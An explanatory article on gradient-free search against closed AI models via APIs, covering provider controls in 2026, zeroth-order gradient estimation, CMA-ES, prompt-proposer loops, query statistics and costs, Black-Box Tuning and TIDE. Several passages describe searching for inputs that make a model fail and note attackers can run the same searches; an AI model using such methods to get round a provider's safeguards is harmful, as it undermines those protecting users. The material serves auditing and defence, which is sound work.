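# Gradient-free optimization for steering, testing and patching closed AI models through an API

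## What outsiders can control and observe in a closed model

Gradient-free optimization is a family of search methods that improve a score by trying candidates, measuring how each one does, and using the results to pick the next. These methods don't use the score's derivatives, so they work even on closed AI models, whose insides the searcher cannot see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights (the billions of numbers a model learns in training) of their best language models on their own servers. They sell use of the models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's program send text and get text back. Companies that build on these models, and researchers who test them from outside, can often optimize only what they send and what they do with the reply. They search for instructions that steer a model's behavior, inputs that make it fail, and filters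 that catch the failures.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot, which runs on a closed model, occasionally recommends an adult dose for a child. The *provider*, which trained and runs the model, wants the mistake to be rare for all its customers and has to consider how a fix would affect the model's other abilities. The *deployer*, here the pharmacy chain, wants the mistake gone from its own product and need not care whether the model still makes it elsewhere. An *outside auditor*, such as a university group or a safety institute, wants to learn how often the mistake happens, which wordings trigger it, and whether the provider's public assurances are accurate.

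Some auditors get special access, but most have the same API access as any other customer. This lets them write their own instructions for the model, but then they are testing the model and not the pharmacy's chatbot. If they test the chatbot through its chat window, they control only the user's messages. Attackers have the same two options and can run the same searches.

### Why an API rules out ordinary training

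A language model reads and writes *tokens*: short words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The first layer replaces every token with its *embedding*, a list of numbers (often several thousand), and later layers transform those lists using the weights. The last layer produces one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's *logit*. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

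$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of token more random as it increases. The server draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

Ordinary training improves the weights with a *gradient*, a list of derivatives that measure how much a score would change if each weight rose slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient in one backward pass through the layers, and training then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. The backward pass requires the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to its answer), and an API provides neither.

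An outsider controls the prompt but can't compute a gradient for it. Someone with the weights can compute how the score depends on the prompt's embeddings, which gives a good hint about which token to swap. An outsider can only send whole tokens through the API, so they can't move a prompt partway from "never" to "rarely", and the output they get back is randomly sampled. They have to try a change and see whether the scores go up.

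### The common setup

Almost every search in this field fits one formula. Let $x$ be the thing the outsider chooses (a prompt, a setting or a filter) from a set $X$ of allowed options. Let $u$ be a test input from a collection $D$, let $y$ be the answer that comes back, and let $s(u,y)$ be the score that a judge gives the answer. The objective is the average score, and the search looks for the option that makes it largest:

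$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x,u)}\big[s(u,y)\big], \qquad x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} J(x)$$

$M$ is the closed model. The outsider cannot compute $J(x)$ exactly and estimates it from $n$ trials:

$$\hat J(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(u_i, y_i)$$

Each trial normally takes one query to the model and one call to the judge, so the price of queries limits how many candidates a search can compare and how precisely.

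For the pharmacy, $x$ might be a system prompt (the standing instructions in front of every conversation), $D$ a few hundred questions about medicines, and $s$ equal to 1 when the answer is both safe and useful. If the judge only penalizes dangerous answers, a prompt that makes the chatbot refuse everything can get the top score. In red-teaming, where a tester hunts for failures, $x$ is the user's message and the score rises when the model misbehaves. For a filter, $x$ might be the threshold above which it blocks an answer. The threshold doesn't change what the model writes, so the pharmacy can record a batch of answers once and rescore them at every threshold without querying the model again.

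$M$ usually covers more than the neural network. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), its Claude Fable 5 model runs safety classifiers both on each request and while the model writes its answer. When a classifier declines, the API returns a refusal and a category such as "cyber" or "bio". An outsider's score therefore describes the whole service, although the category helps to distinguish a classifier's block from a refusal the model wrote itself. One category, "reasoning_extraction", covers requests that break Anthropic's terms against reverse engineering or duplicating model outputs, so some probing can trigger a block.

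### Controls, readouts and how they have narrowed

The most important control is the system prompt. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes it as instructions that the model should follow regardless of what the user sends (OpenAI calls it a developer message for newer models). A customer can also put worked examples in the prompt, each with a question and the kind of answer wanted. Both are plain text, and all three providers accept them.

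Other controls, such as temperature and top-p, change how each token is drawn. Top-p limits the draw to the most probable tokens. *Logit bias* adds a chosen number to a token's logit before the draw. At temperature 1, a bias of $b$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$, so a bias of 1 raises a token's probability from 50% to about 73%. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, where −100 should ban the token and 100 should make it the only one selected. With *assistant prefill*, the customer writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Some APIs also return log probabilities (logprobs) with the text. According to OpenAI's reference, its API can return them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

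Many of these numerical controls disappeared from newer models during 2026. Anthropic dropped prefill with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Opus 4.7 (released in April), Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) to a non-default value. Code written for the small Haiku 4.5 can fail on its October successor, Haiku 5.5, if it uses prefill or sampling settings. At least one model Anthropic serves still has these settings. A November entry on text watermarks discusses requests to Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature.

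OpenAI made a similar cut in September when it released GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't support custom temperature or top-p and doesn't return logprobs (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't announce the return of any of these features. OpenAI's general reference still lists the fields, with a warning that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A search tool that relies on the reference alone may therefore send settings that the model doesn't accept.

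Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warned that a temperature below 1.0 could cause looping or worse results, especially on hard mathematical tasks. Google now notes in sample code that temperature, top-k and top-p are "deprecated and ignored". In a blog post about Google's migration guide, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach names Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as models that behave this way, and points out that a request can remain valid even though its settings no longer have the effect its author expected. This is worse for a search than an error message, because a program that tunes temperature on such a model will keep collecting scores even though every difference it finds is noise.

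Google's support for logprobs is less consistent. Its *Generate content with the Gemini API* includes fields for them, but a developer's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reported that the newer Interactions API omits them. The launch entries for Gemini 4 in Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) mention neither logprobs nor sampling settings.

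| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controls** | | | |
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examples in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature, top-p | Not on GPT-6 Astra; elsewhere depends on the model | Non-default values cause an error on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and can on Haiku 5.5 | Deprecated; Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them |
| Logit bias | In the Chat Completions reference; depends on the model | None in the release notes | No field among the listed generation settings |
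| Assistant prefill | No dedicated field | Not on Opus 4.6 or Fable 5; can cause an error on Haiku 5.5 | No dedicated field |
| Reasoning effort | Yes, but GPT-6 Astra has no "none" level | Yes, five levels on Opus 5 | Yes, three or four levels on Gemini 4 |
| Fine-tuning endpoint | Existing active customers only, until 6 January 2027 | None in the release notes | Yes, for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| **Readouts** | | | |
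| Text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logprobs | Not on GPT-6 Astra; elsewhere depends on the model | None in the release notes | In the older GenerateContent API; reportedly missing from the Interactions API |

Losing logprobs probably hurts a search most. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the chance that an answer opens with a harmful word from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the API returns that word's logprob, one query before the change and one after it are enough to show the tenfold rise. With text alone, the outsider would need about a thousand queries after the change to see even one such answer. The fixed temperature matters less, but setting it near zero used to make answers more repeatable and two prompts easier to compare. OpenAI's API reference also lists a "seed" field for repeatable sampling, but OpenAI has deprecated it, and it never guaranteed identical results.

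Providers have expanded some controls in the meantime. Customers can now set how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and Anthropic calls this effort setting the primary control for steering Claude Opus 5. It has five values on that model, so a search can try them all. Several recent Claude models also accept new system messages mid-conversation. Customers can also control parts of the providers' filtering. OpenAI lets them request moderation of both the input and the output, in a mode that either only scores the text or blocks it, and Google's request format has a threshold for each category of harm.

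New restrictions also apply to text. With Claude Fable 5.2, a program gets an error if it edits the system prompt and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. A search that tests many system prompts on long conversations therefore has to leave out that reasoning or rerun each conversation from the start. Fable 5 never returns its raw chain of thought, only a summary if the customer asks for one.

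A method's published results may therefore not carry over to the models people now use. For example, a search that depends on logprobs cannot run on GPT-6 Astra, even if it worked well on an older model. Every model in the table supports searches that only rewrite prompts and read answers.

### Fine-tuning is the provider's own gradient training

A fine-tuning endpoint lets a customer change a model's weights through an API without seeing the gradients. The customer uploads examples of good answers, the provider computes the gradients and trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets the name of a new model to call. Because the training uses gradients, fine-tuning is an alternative to gradient-free search, not a form of it.

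Fine-tuning produces a separate model. A tuning job at Google outputs one that combines newly learned parameters with the original. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI models through Azure, describes a method that works with a lower-rank approximation of the original weight matrix. The usual version of this method leaves a large matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the tuned model uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million.

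Reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI launched in May 2025, comes close to the common formula. A grader scores the model's answers, and training pushes the average score up. The objective is the same $J$, but the provider adjusts weights with gradients, while an outsider would adjust a prompt by trial and error.

In June 2025, OpenAI added training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to its fine-tuning platform for the GPT-4.1 family. Eleven months later, it began closing the platform. Since 7 May 2026, OpenAI has accepted no fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. Since 2 July, it has also rejected jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs. Fine-tuned models run only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists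 a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, and 14 January 2027 for those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will therefore have nine days to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity, which it says is possible in some cases.

Google, by contrast, made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. That model is still widely used but is a generation older than Gemini 4, and Google didn't mention tuning in its launch entries for the Gemini 4 models. Microsoft lists the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families as tunable on its own platform, along with open models such as Llama. Deployers can therefore still buy gradient training in late 2026 but, judging by these announcements, not for the newest models from any of the three providers.

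### What "changing the model" can mean

Strictly speaking, changing a model means changing its weights. Only the provider can do this for every customer who uses a version, for example by retraining it to stop recommending adult doses for children. Fine-tuning comes close, but it produces an altered copy for one customer and leaves the original unchanged.

The pharmacy can apply an external patch to its own deployment. It can add a line about children to the system prompt, or put a filter behind the model that holds back any answer containing a dose until it passes a second check. The patch may work very well for the pharmacy's customers, and it lasts as long as the pharmacy keeps it in place and the provider's model keeps responding to it in the same way. Anyone who calls the same model with a different API key gets the old behavior.

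An auditor who finds a wording that makes the model give the wrong dose, or a user who finds one that makes it give the right dose, has changed one answer or one kind of answer, but has not lastingly changed the model. Such an input is good evidence about the model because others can send it again and count how often it works. It changes the model itself only if the provider trains on it, which an outsider can request but cannot do through the API.

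## How search without gradients works and what it costs

An outsider who can score candidates but can't differentiate the score can either estimate the gradient from the scores or use the scores directly to choose which candidates to keep and vary. Estimating the gradient only makes sense when the candidate is a list of numbers, such as the weights of a filter.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

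Let $f(x)$ be a score to lower, such as a failure rate, and let $x$ be a list of $d$ numbers. Nudging each number separately to see how the score changes takes $d+1$ scores. A zeroth-order method can instead nudge all the numbers at once in a random direction. According to *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019), Polyak discussed such a method in 1987. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), nobody had worked out how the number of scores these methods need grows with $d$ until Nesterov's 2011 preprint, *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*. Later papers usually cite the journal version, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017).

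The derivation starts by replacing $f$ with an average of its values near $x$:

$$f_\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_v\big[f(x+\mu v)\big]$$

Here $v$ is a list of $d$ independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and $\mu$ sets how far from $x$ the average reaches. This smoothed function has a gradient even where $f$ has a kink or a jump. To find that gradient, write $y = x + \mu v$ and spell out the average as an integral:

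$$f_\mu(x)=\frac{1}{(2\pi\mu^2)^{d/2}}\int f(y)\,e^{-\|y-x\|^2/(2\mu^2)}\,dy$$

Now $x$ appears only inside the bell curve, so there is no need to differentiate $f$. Differentiating the bell curve multiplies it by $(y-x)/\mu^2$, which equals $v/\mu$. This gives

$$\nabla f_\mu(x)=\mathbb{E}_v\left[\frac{f(x+\mu v)}{\mu}\,v\right]=\mathbb{E}_v\left[\frac{f(x+\mu v)-f(x)}{\mu}\,v\right]$$

The second equality holds because $v$ averages to zero, so subtracting $f(x)v/\mu$ leaves the mean unchanged. Without the subtraction, if $f(x)=3$ and $\mu=0.01$, each term contains $300v$, and an average over a few directions is almost entirely noise. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) gives this high variance as the reason the subtracted form is popular.

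A search can't compute the full average, so it draws $N$ random directions:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(x+\mu v_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,v_i$$

It then moves from $x$ to $x-\eta\hat g$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and repeats. Each step takes $N+1$ scores.

On average $\hat g$ equals the gradient of $f_\mu$, which differs slightly from the gradient of $f$. Nesterov proves that this bias is at most $\tfrac{\mu}{2}L(d+3)^{3/2}$ if the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A two-sided estimator divides $f(x+\mu v)-f(x-\mu v)$ by $2\mu$. This reduces the bias to order $\mu^2$ when the second derivatives of $f$ also change gradually, but needs $2N$ scores per step. With exact scores, a small enough $\mu$ makes the bias negligible with either estimator.

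Shrinking $\mu$ doesn't help with the variance. As $\mu$ goes to zero, each term tends to $(\nabla f\cdot v)\,v$, whose expected squared length Nesterov bounds by $(d+4)\|\nabla f\|^2$. A single estimate can therefore be much longer than the true gradient, and most of that length is noise.

For example, take $f(a,b)=a^2+2b^2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where the score is 3 and the true gradient is $(2,4)$. Let $\mu=0.1$ and suppose the first random direction is $(0.5,-1)$.

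- The score at $(1.05,\,0.9)$ is 2.7225, so the slope along this direction is $(2.7225-3)/0.1=-2.775$. Multiplying by the direction gives the estimate $(-1.39,\,2.78)$, whose first component has the wrong sign.
- A second direction, $(1.2,\,0.4)$, leads to a score of 3.4176, a slope of 4.176 and the estimate $(5.01,\,1.67)$.
- The average of the two estimates is $(1.81,\,2.22)$, which is about 13 degrees away from the true gradient.
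- With $\eta=0.1$, the search moves to about $(0.82,\,0.78)$, where the score is 1.88.

The first estimate was poor because one direction reveals only whether the score rises or falls along that line, so the estimate always points along the direction or straight against it. (It is also slightly off in size. The exact slope is −3, and the two-sided estimator would have given −3 here.)

### The cost of dimension

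Two numbers are easy, but the estimate gets much worse as $d$ grows. It has one component along the true gradient, with an average length of $\|\nabla f\|$, and $d-1$ components at right angles to it, which are pure noise. Each noise component has variance $\|\nabla f\|^2/N$, so together they add about $d\,\|\nabla f\|^2/N$ to the squared length. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore roughly

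$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{1}{1+d/N}=\frac{N}{N+d}$$

Suppose $x$ holds the embeddings of a 20-token prompt, with 4,096 numbers per token, so $d$ is 81,920. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses this estimator to optimize embeddings like these, though ordinary APIs don't accept embeddings. With 100 random directions, the cosine is about 0.035, which is an angle of 88 degrees. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 27,300 directions.

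A direction with a cosine of 0.035 still points slightly downhill, so the search makes progress, but slowly. On a smooth function, the guaranteed improvement from a well-chosen step is proportional to $\cos^2\theta$, so a step based on 100 directions is worth about 1/820 of a true gradient step. The search needs more than 80,000 scores to match one gradient step, while someone with the model's weights needs a single backward pass. If $x$ is just five filter weights, five random directions give half a gradient step.

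A better algorithm can't avoid this slowdown in general. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied convex functions (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms) whose scores are random. Their algorithms could score two points on the same random draw, much as an outsider can run two system prompts on the same question. They proved that to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value on the hardest problems, every such algorithm needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, while a method with access to gradients needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. An algorithm that can score only one point per draw needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ draws. When an algorithm averages over $m$ directions per step, their error bound is larger than with true gradients by a factor of $\sqrt{1+d/m}$, which is one divided by the cosine above.

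Gasnikov and colleagues point out that this proof doesn't carry over to exact scores, but they cite a newer result showing that the factor $d$ is also unavoidable there for smooth convex functions over a wide range of accuracies. The factor falls to about $\sqrt d$ if the searcher knows that the best $x$ lies in a region where the sum of the coordinates' absolute values is limited, which favors solutions that change only a few numbers.

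These are worst-case results, and some real problems are much easier. MeZO, which fine-tunes language models using only forward passes, works on models with around a billion weights, where a penalty of $d$ would seem to rule this out. This may be because the score depends on far fewer directions than there are weights, but Gasnikov and colleagues stress that this is a hypothesis. There is also no reason to expect a closed model's failure rate to be convex, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a search will find the best settings, even with unlimited queries.

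### Three searches that skip the gradient

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, is a good choice for continuous settings, provided there aren't too many of them. It draws candidates from a normal distribution, which one can picture as a cloud with a center, a width and a shape. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, recommends a default of $4+\lfloor 3\ln d\rfloor$ candidates per round, which is 6 for two numbers and 10 for ten. Each round has four steps:

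1. Draw the candidates from the cloud and score them.
2. Rank them and move the center to a weighted average of the better half.
3. Widen the cloud if recent moves of the center went in similar directions, and narrow it if they cancelled out.
4. Stretch the cloud along the directions in which the good candidates lay.

Suppose the center is again at $(1,1)$ for the function in the example, and the best three of six candidates are $(0.9,\,0.5)$, $(0.6,\,0.7)$ and $(1.3,\,0.8)$, with scores of 1.31, 1.34 and 2.97. Hansen's default weights for them are about 64%, 28% and 8%, so the search moves the center to $(0.85,\,0.58)$, which has a score of 1.39, without computing a slope.

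Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, it behaves the same whether a judge grades from 1 to 10 or on some stretched version of that scale. It has trouble with ties and with heavy noise. Hansen advises stopping to reconsider the objective when many candidates tie. Ties will be common if failures are rare, since a prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 60% chance of showing no failures on 50 test cases. CMA-ES also needs a $d\times d$ matrix to describe the shape of the cloud, which would have 6.7 billion entries for the 20-token prompt.

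Bayesian optimization suits small menus, and also a handful of continuous settings, when each score is expensive. After every score, it refits a statistical model (usually a Gaussian process) that predicts the score of each untested option and how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks the next option by a rule such as expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(J(x)-J_{\text{best}},\,0)\big]$$

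$J$ is the objective from the previous section, which the search tries to raise, and $J_{\text{best}}$ is the best score so far.

Suppose the pharmacy chain is choosing among 40 combinations of eight system prompts and five levels of reasoning effort, and its best result so far is 90% good answers. The model predicts 90% for combination A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 88% for combination B, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected improvement is 0.4 points for A and 1.2 points for B. The search therefore tests B, even though its predicted score is lower, then refits the model and chooses again.

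This saves queries only if results for one option help predict results for others. Effort levels have a natural order, so a good result at "high" makes a good result one level down more likely. Prompts have no such order, and two that differ only by the word "not" may produce very different results. With only five or ten options, testing them all is simpler.

For free text, the most practical option is to have a second language model, the proposer, write the candidates. The searcher gives the proposer a task description, the best prompts so far with their scores, and some transcripts of failures. The proposer writes, say, five new prompts. The target model answers the test cases using each one, and a judge scores the answers. The searcher then adds the results to the history, drops the weakest prompts and starts the next round.

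If the transcripts show that the pharmacy's chatbot gives adult doses when a parent doesn't mention the child's weight, the proposer may suggest an instruction to ask for age and weight before giving any dose. A search that swaps random tokens would almost never find that instruction. The proposer does better partly because a transcript contains much more information than a single score. It has also learned from its training which sentences are plausible instructions, so it doesn't explore most of the space. But the search isn't guaranteed to converge, and a proposer can spend many rounds paraphrasing one idea.

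### Telling a better candidate from a lucky one

All of these methods work with noisy scores. The model's answers vary randomly, the test cases are only a sample of what users will ask, and the judge makes mistakes. More trials average out the first two kinds of noise. They don't correct for a judge that consistently passes one kind of bad answer, and the search can then find prompts that produce that kind of answer.

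Noise is especially bad for finite differences, which divide a small change in the score by the small number $\mu$. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the noise is independent, the estimated slope has variance $2\sigma^2/\mu^2$. For a pass/fail score with a failure rate around 10%, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.09, so with $\mu=0.1$, one trial at each point gives a slope with variance of about 18. To reduce the standard error to 0.1, the outsider needs about 1,800 trials at each point, or 180,000 with $\mu=0.01$. A larger $\mu$ requires fewer trials but increases the bias.

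Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026) show in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* that the $1/\mu^2$ term disappears if both scores share the same randomness and the noise changes gradually with $x$. API users can put the same questions to both candidates, but they can't reliably make the model repeat its random draws.

When an outsider compares two candidates directly, the number of trials depends on how common failures are and how much the rates differ. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation for the trials per candidate is

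$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 independent trials per candidate, while distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 200.

With 500 trials each, the prompt with the 1% failure rate will fail about 5 times and the one with the 2% rate about 10 times. In about one such comparison in eight, the worse prompt will, by chance, do at least as well as the better one.

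Picking the best of many candidates makes this worse. If 30 prompts all have a true failure rate of 2% and the outsider tests each on 500 cases, the luckiest will typically show about 4 failures, or 0.8%. The search will appear to have cut failures by more than half, even though all the prompts are equally good. The usual remedy is to test the winner again on fresh cases and report only that result. Comparing all 29 alternatives with the current prompt, while keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5%, requires a stricter threshold for each comparison, which raises the 2,300 trials to about 4,700. A deployer who wants a guarantee about a chosen filter also needs a confidence bound on its error rate.

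The trials also have to be independent. Asking 500 questions five times each produces 2,500 answers, but a model that fails a question once is more likely to fail it again. If the correlation between two answers to the same question is 0.5, these answers carry about as much information as 830 independent ones. New questions usually add more information than repeats, although repeats are useful for measuring how random the model is on each question.

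Testing both prompts on the same questions can save a lot of trials. In the ideal case, the old prompt fails 2% of the time, and the new one fixes half of those failures and causes no new ones. About 800 shared questions are then enough to detect the improvement, because the new prompt does better on every question where the results differ. The real saving is smaller, since randomness in the model's answers will also produce differences unrelated to the prompts.

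### What a search costs

The number of queries is the number of candidates $K$ times the number of test cases $m$ times the number of answers $r$ sampled for each case. The total cost is

$$\text{cost}=K\,m\,r\,(c_{\text{target}}+c_{\text{judge}})+P\,c_{\text{proposer}}$$

where each $c$ is the price of one call and $P$ is the number of calls to the proposer. When a judge is plain code, such as a check for a forbidden word, $c_{\text{judge}}$ is practically zero.

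OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and its changelog listed no change to these prices through late November. A search that tests 30 system prompts on 500 cases, with one answer per case for each prompt, would need 15,000 queries. If each query used 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the 15 million input tokens would cost $30 and the 7.5 million output tokens would cost $75, for a total of $105, or 0.7 cents per query.

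A judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 for each answer adds another $45 with GPT-6.1 Sol, or $2.25 with GPT-6 Luna, a small model that costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The cheaper judge isn't worth using if it misses the failures that the search is supposed to remove. The proposer adds less than 50 cents at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices if it makes six calls that each read 20,000 tokens of history and write 3,000 tokens.

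Reasoning can change the total much more, because reasoning tokens count as output even if the customer never sees them. If the model spends 2,000 tokens on reasoning before each 500-token answer, the $105 becomes $405. A budget should be based on a few dozen real calls at the intended effort level, because the length of the visible answer can be a poor guide to the bill.

Two discounts suit this kind of work. Storing a prompt in GPT-6.1 Sol's cache costs $2.50 per million tokens and reading it back costs $0.10, so a long system prompt sent with 500 questions costs close to the full price once and 5% of it afterwards, as long as it stays in the cache. Since November, OpenAI has also offered 30% off for customers who can wait up to two hours for an answer and 40% off for those who can wait up to eight. It lists GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna for this option, but not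 GPT-6.1 Sol. If each round depends on the last, ten rounds with an eight-hour window could take more than three days. The changelog entry that introduced GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't include a price, so anyone who plans to use it will need to look up the current rate first.

The $105 search is too small to find a prompt that lowers a 2% failure rate to 1%. With 2,300 cases per prompt, the search would cost $483 before judge calls. Two stages are usually better. The outsider can first test all 30 prompts on 200 difficult questions, chosen so that the current prompt fails on about 20% of them. This costs $42 and is enough to detect a prompt that halves the failures. The outsider can then test the best three on 2,300 ordinary questions each for another $48. The second stage is needed because a prompt that does well on difficult questions may do worse on ordinary ones, for example by refusing too often.

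No such trick makes a zeroth-order search over tens of thousands of numbers practical. Matching one gradient step on a 20-token prompt takes more than 80,000 scores. If an API accepted embeddings at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices and each score took 500 test cases, those scores would cost about $290,000.

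## Steering through embeddings and token probabilities

A search over a prompt's embeddings becomes practical if it chooses a few hundred numbers instead of tens of thousands. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can work when the service accepts embeddings as input, which ordinary chat APIs don't. Some later methods leave the prompt unchanged and change the probabilities of the tokens the model writes.

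### Black-Box Tuning

Sun and colleagues worked with RoBERTa-large, an open model that fills in missing words. They put 50 artificial tokens in front of every input. Each token has an embedding of 1,024 numbers, so the whole prompt has 51,200, far too many for CMA-ES. They therefore searched over a list $z$ of only 500 numbers and computed the prompt $p$ from it:

$$p = p_0 + Az$$

Here $p_0$ holds the embeddings of 50 random tokens, and $A$ is a fixed matrix of random numbers with 51,200 rows and 500 columns. Any change to $z$ moves all 50 embeddings, but the prompt stays within one random 500-dimensional slice of the full 51,200-dimensional space.

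Sun and colleagues expected a random slice to contain a good prompt because of earlier evidence that a language model needs few adjustable numbers to learn a new task. Other researchers had tuned a few hundred numbers, projected at random onto all of RoBERTa's weights, and got 90% of the performance of full training. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, the search had trouble finding a good prompt in a slice with 100 dimensions, and with 1,000 it sometimes found prompts that did well on the training examples but worse on new ones.

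In each round, CMA-ES proposed 20 versions of $z$, and the model processed the training examples with each resulting prompt. For film reviews, the input ended with "It was" and a blank, and the score depended on the logits of "great" and "bad" at the blank. The search stopped after 8,000 API calls, or 400 rounds. Each call covered the whole training set of 16 examples per class, so a two-class task took 256,000 evaluations of individual sentences.

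On the film reviews, Black-Box Tuning was 89.6% accurate, compared with 79.8% for a handwritten prompt and 85.4% for training all the model's weights on the same 32 examples. Over seven tasks, it averaged 73.0, compared with 62.6 for handwritten prompts and 78.9 for full training.

The paper's headline average is higher, at 83.9, but for three of the seven tasks the search began from a prompt that Sun and colleagues had already trained on a large public dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. On a task very similar to that dataset, starting from the trained prompt raised accuracy from 46.6% to 83.8%. Full training was done without this advantage, so 73.0 against 78.9 is the fairer comparison.

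Black-Box Tuning also did better than gradient-based tuning of the same kind of prompt, which averaged 63.5 without the head start. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient-based tuning overfits the few training examples. The restriction to 500 numbers may also have helped.

The method needs logits as well as embeddings. The results were much worse when Sun and colleagues used plain accuracy as the objective. With 32 examples, accuracy can take only 33 values, so many candidates tie.

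### TIDE

Black-Box Tuning finds one prompt for a whole task. Saglam and Kalogerias search again for every input. Their method, TIDE (test-time iterative detoxification via embeddings), tries to make a model's continuation of a text less toxic. It uses Google's Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, as the judge. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Generate a completion from the current embeddings and score it.
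2. Add random noise to the embedding of every token in the prompt, then generate and score another completion. Do this 8 or 16 times, depending on the model.
3. Combine the differences in score into an estimated gradient, using the one-sided estimator from the previous section, and scale it to a fixed length.
4. Move the embeddings a set distance in the opposite direction. If their cosine similarity to the original prompt falls below 0.2, pull them back to that limit.
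5. Score a completion from the new embeddings. Stop if the score is below 0.5, and otherwise begin another iteration, up to a maximum of ten.

A Perspective score of 0.5 means a text is as likely to be toxic as not, and classifications at this cutoff match those of human raters 88% of the time. Stopping the optimization at this cutoff uses fewer queries and keeps the embeddings closer to the original.

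Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on four open models without safety training. The hardest test used 1,199 prompts from a collection that tends to provoke toxic text. For each prompt, they collected three completions of 20 tokens each at a temperature of 0.1 and counted the prompt as a failure if any completion scored above 0.5. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a larger model of the same family assigns the text a higher probability.

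The main competing method was RAD, which uses a separately trained reward model to adjust the probability of each token during generation. The table shows RAD at the strength setting whose perplexity is closest to TIDE's. The last column is the average number of iterations multiplied by the number of completions TIDE scores per iteration.

| Model | Failures: no steering | Failures: RAD | Failures: TIDE | Perplexity: no steering | Perplexity: RAD | Perplexity: TIDE | TIDE evaluations per prompt |
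|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 3.54 | 5.19 | 5.21 | 54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 20.2% | 0.3% | 4.28 | 4.41 | 4.20 | 15 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 58.8% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 3.36 | 4.31 | 4.57 | 22 |
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% | 12.0% | 0.3% | 4.13 | 5.50 | 5.53 | 29 |

TIDE nearly eliminated failures on three of the models but made the text less fluent on all but Qwen. Another baseline, SASA, had almost no effect at its usual strengths, because the model's probabilities at this temperature are too concentrated for it to shift. Saglam and Kalogerias also ran four older methods on GPT-2 Large. One of them, DeStein, lowered the average worst score per prompt to 0.12, compared with 0.16 for TIDE, but its perplexity was 8.7.

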